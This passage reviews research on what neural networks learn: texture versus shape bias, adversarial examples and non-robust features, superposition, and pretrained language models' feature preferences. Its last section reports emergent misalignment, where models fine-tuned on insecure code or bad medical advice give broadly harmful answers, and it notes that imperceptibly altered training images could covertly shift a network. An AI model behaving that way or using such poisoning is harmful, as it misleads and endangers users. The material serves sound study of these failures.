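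To replace the test, Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 pictures from 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. People agreed much better on these pictures, with scores of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. For each cue, a network's score is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right answer in its list of guesses, so a correct second guess scores half as much as a correct first guess. For a standard ResNet-50, the texture score is 49% of the two scores combined, which suggests no preference for either cue. On the original images, it was 77%.

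However, the new pictures show one cue at a time, so they test how well a network can use each cue alone. A network that uses both cues equally well on their own might still follow texture when they conflict. The 49% result therefore shows that ResNet-50 can use shape, but it does not contradict the choices Geirhos and colleagues observed.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, remove one cue from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy falls, rather than using images with conflicting cues. They object that the textures in the original experiment also contained colours and small pieces of shape, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged answers based on shape.

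They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a three-by-three grid of tiles and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the object's overall shape. Shuffling a six-by-six grid also disrupted the shape of smaller parts, which they call local shape. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part under the same time limits as before, but chose from a list of written names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

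| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 (small convolutional network) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

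The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was removed from the images, but only 28% when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The shuffled tiles were about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches that were almost enough for the restricted network to classify ImageNet images. So the standard ResNet-50 seems to have learned to use larger structures, even though smaller ones would have worked nearly as well.

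The 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, though, because the texture filter was much weaker than the shuffling. In the researchers' checks, which used almost the same settings, the filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18% of the measured shape. A stronger texture filter might have reduced the network's performance far more. Shuffling also adds false edges between the tiles. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they could only reduce each cue and that their methods may introduce such artefacts.

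Comparisons within a single column are safer, because people and networks saw the same altered pictures. With texture suppressed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network depended on texture more than people did. It also depended more on shape. People lost the least accuracy in every column, probably because they could use whatever cues remained.

Modern training greatly reduced the gap without changing the architecture, as the two ResNet-50 rows show. What the pictures showed also affected which cues a network used. When Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, it relied heavily on texture, probably because fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above. On most medical datasets, it relied strongly on colour.

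### What blurring does

More recent networks have often scored closer to people on the cue-conflict test. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify images, had one of the highest scores, with a shape bias of 99%. Some took this as a sign that learning to generate images leads to more human-like vision. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, and wondered whether this step alone could explain the score.

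They tested the idea on a large version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, by blurring the test pictures and leaving the network's weights unchanged. The test pictures came from a benchmark with 17 sets of altered images, including silhouettes, sketches and noisy photographs as well as the cue-conflict images. Besides shape bias, the benchmark measures error consistency, which is how far a network and a person make mistakes on the same images. The formula is

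κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a network are each right about 80% of the images. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, so p_e is 0.68. If they actually match on 80% of the images, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. This measure can expose differences that accuracy hides, because two classifiers can have the same number of errors but make them on entirely different images.

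| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, sharp pictures | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring the pictures raised the network's shape bias to the human level and made its errors more human-like than Imagen's. It had a similar effect on almost all the other networks tested. An older ResNet with 101 layers reached a shape bias of 80% on blurred pictures, nearly as high as that of the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on stylised pictures.

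Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because people also see the pictures without much fine detail. The eye blurs incoming light, and the early stages of vision pick up even less detail when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The researchers chose the amount of blur by testing several settings on the benchmark itself, which could have made the result look better than it is. But published measurements of human vision at that viewing time implied almost the same amount, and filtering the pictures according to those measurements again gave an error consistency of about 0.37.

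The remaining gap in error consistency is 0.06, about half of what it was with Imagen. Some of the improvement came with a drop in accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is the same as people's. Accuracy and error consistency conflict to some extent, because a network that makes no mistakes cannot share any with people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that an error consistency of 0.674 is possible in principle, at an accuracy of 67%. They did not test longer viewing times, when people see more detail and make fewer mistakes.

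Blurring removes much of the texture and leaves the network little except shape to use, so the blurred network's shape bias of 96% does not show a preference for shape. The same weights gave a shape bias of 60% on sharp pictures, so the score depends on both the network and the pictures. A lack of visible detail cannot fully explain why people choose shape, because people in the 2018 experiment recognised almost all the plain texture pictures after seeing them for the same fifth of a second.

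Changes to training can also bring networks closer to people. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks shifted towards shape when their training pictures imitated the development of human sight. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the balance between two training goals, labelling images and modelling what images look like. Shape bias and error consistency were both highest for a mixture of the two. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, found that standard image networks still favoured texture on a new set of cue-conflict images, and that guidance from a language model moved them towards shape.

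### Whether texture is the simpler cue

The surviving finding is that networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way usually classify images by texture when it conflicts with shape, while people usually classify them by shape. Hermann and colleagues obtained nearly the same score for ResNet-50 as the original experiment. The difference matters in practice, since people and networks agreed on almost all the original photographs but gave opposite answers on most of the images they could classify by either cue. But convolutional networks can detect shape and learn to rely on it, so the preference for texture is not a fixed property of their design.

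The preference is much less clearly a simplicity bias. Texture and shape probably did not fit the ImageNet training data equally well, so the preference need not reflect an inductive bias. Small crops often removed an object's shape, and many of the classes are dog breeds with similar outlines. Figures from Geirhos and colleagues allow a rough comparison. A network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels put the right class among its top five guesses for 86.4% of ordinary photographs. A full ResNet-50 trained and tested on images repainted to remove informative textures did so for 79.0%. Neither figure isolates one cue, because small patches also contain colours and bits of shape, and repainting may damage some outlines. Still, if texture was the more reliable guide to the labels, even a learner with no preference for simple rules could have come to rely on it.

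The evidence that texture is simpler for networks is also weak. Hermann and colleagues compared how much data and training networks needed to learn each cue, which is close to how Marty and colleagues measured simplicity. With the large letters made of small ones, networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. But these letters are very different from photographs of real objects, and nobody seems to have made an equally fair comparison with those.

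Spectral bias concerns how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes, not how much fine detail a picture contains, so it does not predict whether networks will learn coarse shapes before fine textures. The preference for more available cues, which Hermann later studied with Mobahi and others, better explains part of the result, because the texture covers the whole of each cue-conflict image. However, this does not make a rule based on texture simpler to describe.

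The networks' reliance on colour in Scimeca and colleagues' drawings is stronger evidence of a built-in preference, because colour and shape predicted the training labels equally well.

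## Predictive features that people do not see

Besides colour, texture and shape, which people can see but may weigh differently, networks use patterns that people barely notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of an elephant but confidently calls it a clock after such a change. A person might take the change for a harmless flaw in the image.

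Attackers find these changes with the same mathematics used to train the network, but they adjust the image's pixels instead of the network's weights. They calculate how to shift each pixel to make a chosen wrong answer more likely. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in that direction and trims the total change whenever it exceeds a fixed limit. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, letting each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ten steps produced the chosen wrong answer for 99.6% of the images.

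Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes to an image often work because they alter patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by overfitting or by the large number of pixels.

### Useful features and robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. They rescale it so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define two quantities:

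usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach

Here x is an input and δ is a change to it that the attacker picks for each input from a fixed set of allowed changes. A feature is useful if the first quantity is positive and robustly useful if the second is positive too. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

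Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which changes count as small, and people set that limit to match what they would overlook. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

The definition of useful, non-robust features has gaps. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that mixing a robust, predictive feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only its useless part is fragile. Nakkiran considers the definition empty because every data source has non-robust features under it. For every robust feature, another function agrees with it on all inputs from the data source and differs just outside them. The case for taking non-robust features seriously rests on experiments.

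### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show how a feature can be both highly predictive and fragile. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000. Each equals 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

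Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the lean toward the correct label at 0.03 but reduces the noise to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average is then typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is almost always right. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, each feature changes little compared with its own noise. But the shifts are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel as the noise does, and the average lean moves from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sign almost always wrong.

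| | Lean of the average towards the label | Noise in the average | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | +0.03 | 0.01 | 99.87% |
| After the attack | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13% |

The same shift cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that used only this feature would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine this robustness with near-perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a classifier is wrong on a share e of ordinary inputs, it can be right on at most 19e of the attacked ones, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. An error of 0.13% therefore limits accuracy under attack to about 2.6%. More data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the distribution the data are drawn from.

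Changing the training goal does help. Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst version an attacker could make of it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common type of linear classifier and a lean of at least 0.04, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs but less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

### Training on labels that look wrong

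To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. They started with an ordinary ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, they picked a new class, altered the image to make the network assign it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a cat, for example, might be altered faintly towards "deer" and labelled "deer". They limited the average change to about two steps out of 255 in each colour value.

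In one version, they picked the new class at random. In the other, they moved every label to the next class in the list, so cats were labeled as deer and deer as dogs. They trained new networks from scratch on the altered images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
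|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result with moved labels is more surprising, because the visible animal predicted the training label perfectly. A network that relied on the visible animal would label every ordinary cat a deer and get nearly every image wrong.

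The online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper, some of which challenged this experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations add faint traces of features that people can see. When the labels are random, nothing else visible predicts them, so a faint trace may be enough to learn from. A linear classifier using only ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images when trained on the random version. When trained on the version with moved labels, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Visible features may therefore account for a good part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random version, but probably not of the 43.7% from the version with moved labels.

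Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any images. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this information consists of useful features. If the first network mistakes a horse on a green background for a frog, the second can learn that green suggests a frog, which also helps it classify real frogs. The reply seems right, since the information could have helped with the test images only if it predicted their labels.

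Nakkiran showed that some adversarial changes to images contain no predictive features. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different starting weights, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes made by the standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

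Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table shows how the new networks classified ordinary images. A correct answer suggests that a network relied on the alterations, while an answer one class after the correct one suggests that it relied on what people can see.

| Alterations in the training images | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard attack | 43.7% | 16.2% |
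| Ilyas and colleagues, attack on an adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, limit on the total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, limit on each colour value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, changes that fool only one network, limit on each colour value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, but they claim that repairing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on fragile features that predict the label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured the mix of the two kinds by checking whether an attack on one network also changed the answers of four copies trained from other random seeds. Very weak attacks often exploited quirks of the attacked network, while stronger attacks mostly exploited features that the copies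 shared.

Nakkiran also pointed out that, because the experiment is symmetric, someone could make a trained network put 43.7% of ordinary images in a neighbouring class by altering every CIFAR-10 training image this slightly and leaving the correct labels in place. A person who checked the training set would see nothing wrong.

### Training without the fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in much the same way. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. The features that this network uses should carry over from the original, while everything else comes from the random image and so does not predict the label. As a control, they repeated the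 procedure with an ordinary network.

The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The stronger attack has the same limit as the alterations in the relabelling experiment, and the weaker attack has half that limit.

| Training | Ordinary images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
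| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images made ordinary training produce a much less fragile network, but later tests found less protection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of about 12% after training on such images, under a more reliable attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 steps. With a limit of 8 steps, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which would explain the gap. The experiment still supports the view that the data contribute to the fragility.

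### The data or the learner

Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features should count as features. They trained networks on images with only robust or only non-robust features, by ordinary supervised learning and by three methods that need no labels: matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal signals and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79% of the accuracy and non-robust features kept 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the figures were 67% and 13%.

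They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, which also matters for the hypothesis that different learners find the same concepts. But this conclusion depends on counting a feature as truly useful only if every learning method can use it. With supervised learning, the non-robust features still gave 65% of the usual accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, so they do predict labels. Training without labels does less to favor them.

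Another explanation starts from how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 1,000 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and the attacker activates each by 0.02, the reading rises by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, as though the target feature were really there.

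In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks that squeezed up to 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only with an indirect measure. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave a small network as many dimensions as classes, and all 1,000 of their attacks failed. When features overlapped, an attack on one network fooled another 5% of the time if the inputs were independent, but 98% of the time if correlations in the data forced both networks to arrange their features the same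 way.

This is good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues stress that there are other causes. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a formula for exploiting the overlap does not show that the overlap causes the vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training discards non-robust features because they are harmful under attack, which leaves fewer features to store.

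Superposition could also be consistent with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain overlapping combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a new network can learn from them. In that case, the pattern people cannot see would be a blend of many ordinary features rather than a separate feature.

### Effects on people

Some experiments suggest that people are partly sensitive to these patterns. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes designed to fool networks also affect people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this second finding, attributing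 much of the agreement between people and networks to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and to the short list of answers offered. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

The dispute is mainly about images that look strange or meaningless, so it does not settle how people respond to slightly altered photographs. If Veerabadran and colleagues are right, people and networks differ partly in degree. The difference is still very large, since an alteration that completely changes a network's answer leaves people certain that they are looking at an elephant.

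### Reliable but unintended

Like other shortcuts, a non-robust feature works on fresh examples, and it can keep working under a mild distribution shift. Ilyas and colleagues tested their relabelled networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar images on which most networks are somewhat less accurate. The network trained with moved labels still classified 44% of the images correctly.

Such a feature is still unintended if the people who chose the training data wanted the label to depend on the animal in the picture. In that case, altering the image in a way that leaves the animal recognisable should not change the answer. But giving up such a feature can reduce accuracy. In the comparison of ordinary and adversarial training, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.25% to 90.83%.

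Non-robust features may mislead networks even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard networks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are widespread in medical images too. In medicine, whether they are unintended depends on the purpose. Doctors might welcome a sign of disease that no person can see, provided it comes from the disease rather than the scanner.

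### Whether the network finds them simple

As with texture, networks could learn non-robust features without a simplicity bias, because these features improve accuracy. Crawford and colleagues link adversarial examples to a tendency to learn the most simplistic features, but they cite earlier work for this and do not test it.

The experiment with moved labels comes closest to a test of inductive bias, because the visible animal and the invisible alteration both fitted the training labels. Ilyas and colleagues' network mostly followed the alteration. But in one of Nakkiran's two repetitions with a standard attack, the network favoured the animal instead, so the preference depends on details such as the network and the type of limit. The result may also reflect the strength of the invisible cue, because the attack made the alterations as effective as possible against a similar network. Hermann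 and colleagues' networks similarly favoured whichever cue was stronger in the input.

In the example with 10,000 weak features, which rule is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. The description "take the average" is about as short as "use the strong feature", but if each weak feature leaned up or down at random, writing down the directions would take 10,000 bits. If simplicity instead means small weights, the fragile rule, which uses the weak features, is simpler. With weights whose squares add up to 1, the strong feature contributes an average score of 0.9 towards the right answer, while the weak features together contribute 3, whichever way each one leans. The fragile rule is also quick to learn, since a learner that sets its weights by averaging 1,000 labelled examples of the weak features is right about 98% of the time.

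Even whether the rule is fragile depends on how the size of a change is measured. Reversing the strong feature means moving one number by 2. Moving 10,000 numbers by 0.06 each covers a straight-line distance of √10,000 × 0.06 = 6, three times as far. The second change seems smaller only to someone who judges it one feature at a time. Similarly, in a mathematical model of two overlapping classes by Ilyas and colleagues, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and those that limit the attacker.

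A network can also be fragile because the function it learned is too complex. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A stronger preference for simple functions would have protected this network.

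Stevinson and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that pressure towards one kind of simplicity can strengthen one source of fragility. When they increased weight decay, which favours small weights, an image network compressed its internal signals from about 29 effective dimensions to 6. The correlation between attacks on the network and the pattern of its overlapping features rose from 0.14 to 0.79, though this measures the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. A direct test would have to make features that people can and cannot see equally reliable and equally strong, then check which ones networks learn. Scimeca and colleagues ran a similar test for colour and shape, using equally reliable cues.

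## How training history changes what a language model finds simple

Networks that sort digits or drawings usually start from random weights. Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Like any training set, these examples are consistent with many rules, and which rule the model learns depends partly on what it learned in pretraining.

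A network trained from scratch has to learn every feature that a rule uses. A pretrained model may already compute those features, so fine-tuning only has to connect them to the output. Suppose a model computes about 1,000 features of a sentence, including whether it is sarcastic. Specifying that feature takes about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For a network trained from scratch, the rule "answer yes if the sentence is sarcastic" also has to include a way of detecting sarcasm, which could take millions of bits. The features learned in pretraining are something like the vocabulary that makes "green" simpler than "grue" for English speakers.

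Experiments on untrained networks show what preferences a model has before it learns from other data. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained networks on four strings of nine letters, such as aaaabaaaa, for which the right output was b. Three rules fit all four strings: give the middle letter, give the fifth letter, or give the rarest letter. The middle-letter rule is the closest to human grammar, because it treats the string as layers nested inside each other, like clauses in a sentence. On test strings that separated the rules, 79 of 100 transformers gave the rarest letter every time, and 84 of 100 convolutional networks always gave the fifth. No network consistently gave the middle letter. When Wilson and Frank added strings of other lengths, all 100 transformers followed the rarest-letter rule.

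Pretrained models often generalize differently from models trained from scratch. Warstadt's *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition* describes experiments on turning statements into questions. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", and a learner could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The man who has gone has seen the cat", where moving the first "has" produces an ungrammatical question. Models trained from scratch on examples that fit both rules usually moved the first auxiliary, while pretrained models usually moved the main clause's auxiliary.

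The pretrained models might have read questions that showed which rule was right. To check, Warstadt's team pretrained 48 models, some on text filtered to remove about 99% of such questions. The filtering made only a slight difference, and only for written text. In the best case, a model could still learn the right rule from the rest of the language. Most did less well, though, and the filter had missed a few examples that showed the right rule.

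### From surface rules to linguistic ones

The amount of pretraining text matters too. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied when a model starts to prefer rules about grammar to rules about the surface of a sentence. They made 20 tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". In each task's training sentences, the two features always occurred together, so either would predict the label. In the test sentences, they always predicted opposite labels.

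The researchers summarised each model's test answers with a linguistic bias score:

score = (a·d − b·c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and d are the numbers of sentences the model correctly labels yes and no, according to the linguistic rule, and b and c are the numbers it incorrectly labels yes and no. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. If half the sentences should be labeled yes and the model labels 75% of each half correctly, it scores 0.5.

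The researchers pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Before comparing preferences, they checked that each model could learn each feature when nothing else predicted the label. Most could, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with two of the linguistic features. They left out the cases where a model failed this check.

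Only the public model followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The others mostly followed the surface rule. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining | Telling sentences needed before the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
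| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Close to none |

The same ten or thirty sentences can therefore be enough for one model and useless for another. The amount of text may not explain all of this difference, because the researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller text collections, and the public model was also trained on news and web pages that the others were not.

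These results suggest that a feature is not always easy for a model to use once the model represents it. Models with little pretraining could already detect most of the linguistic features, but did not use them when a surface feature also worked. Most of the additional text served to change which features the models relied on.

Most of the models preferred the linguistic rule to one based on sentence length, even without examples that distinguished the two. Counting the words in a sentence takes a very short program, so the models did not simply favour surface features that are easy to program. However, when every word in one class of sentences began with a capital, most models relied on the capitals, and this preference was much harder to overcome.

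### How easily a model can extract a feature

Both features may be present in a model without being equally easy to use. For example, BERT contains enough information to identify who did what to whom in a sentence with over 90% accuracy. But after fine-tuning on a standard dataset, it predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies that the judge followed the lawyer, because the two sentences contain the same words. In that dataset, sentences with the same words had matching meanings only 90% of the time.

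Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a model will use whichever feature it can extract more easily, unless the fine-tuning data contain enough evidence against it. To measure extractability, they trained a model to detect one feature at a time and counted the bits needed to send the correct labels, much as in the compression account of shortcuts. A feature that the model learns to detect quickly takes few bits. The researchers then calculated

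relative extractability = bits for the shortcut / bits for the intended feature

so that a value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

The experiments started with lists of ten numbers and a small network that had not been pretrained. The shortcut, checking whether the list contained a 2, took about 400 bits to encode.

| Intended feature | Bits to encode |
|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 290 |
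| The first two numbers are equal | 175,740 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242,200 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397,640 |

All four rules are easy for a person to state. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, counterexamples in only 0.1% of the training data were enough for the network to ignore the shortcut. But when it had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept making mistakes even with counterexamples in a large part of the data.

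The team then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of the 20 datasets, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to perform almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract, models sometimes used it without seeing any counterexamples.

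The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt had the intended feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, that feature was a film rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. GPT-2 needed counterexamples in 5% of the prompts to stop relying on that word. It needed none in the easiest tasks and needed them in half the prompts in the hardest. The researchers discarded runs in which training had clearly failed, and every task had only one shortcut.

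Lovering and colleagues point out that their correlations do not prove that a model uses a feature because it is easy to extract. A direct test would make a feature easier to extract and change nothing else. Hermann and colleagues did something like this with simple networks. When they amplified one of two cues, the networks shifted towards it. On this evidence, pretraining probably changes which rules are easy for a model to learn. But the features in these experiments are properties of single sentences, and the models are small and old. More recent work covers much broader traits.

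### When a narrow lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a language model develops after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues found it by accident and reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write code with security holes sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Even training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause it.

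A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or bad advice about everything, since both rules fit every training example. Many people would expect the narrow rule. Experts surveyed before the results came out failed to predict the broad one.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, investigated why models learn the broad rule. They needed a model with the narrow rule for comparison, so they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

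loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next word differ from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved much as before. The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, though it had not done so under ordinary fine-tuning.

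The researchers compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. They defined efficiency as how low the training loss gets for a given weight norm, a measure of simplicity that they applied only to the change made by fine-tuning. The broad solution reached a lower loss with a change of the same size. It was also more stable, as its loss rose more slowly when the researchers perturbed the learned weights. When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model drifted back to the broad one.

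A likely reason is that the narrow solution has to make medical advice worse without affecting anything else. If the model already has an internal direction for harmful advice in general, the broad solution only has to push along it. Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad solution had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which fits the idea that it builds on something the model had already learned.

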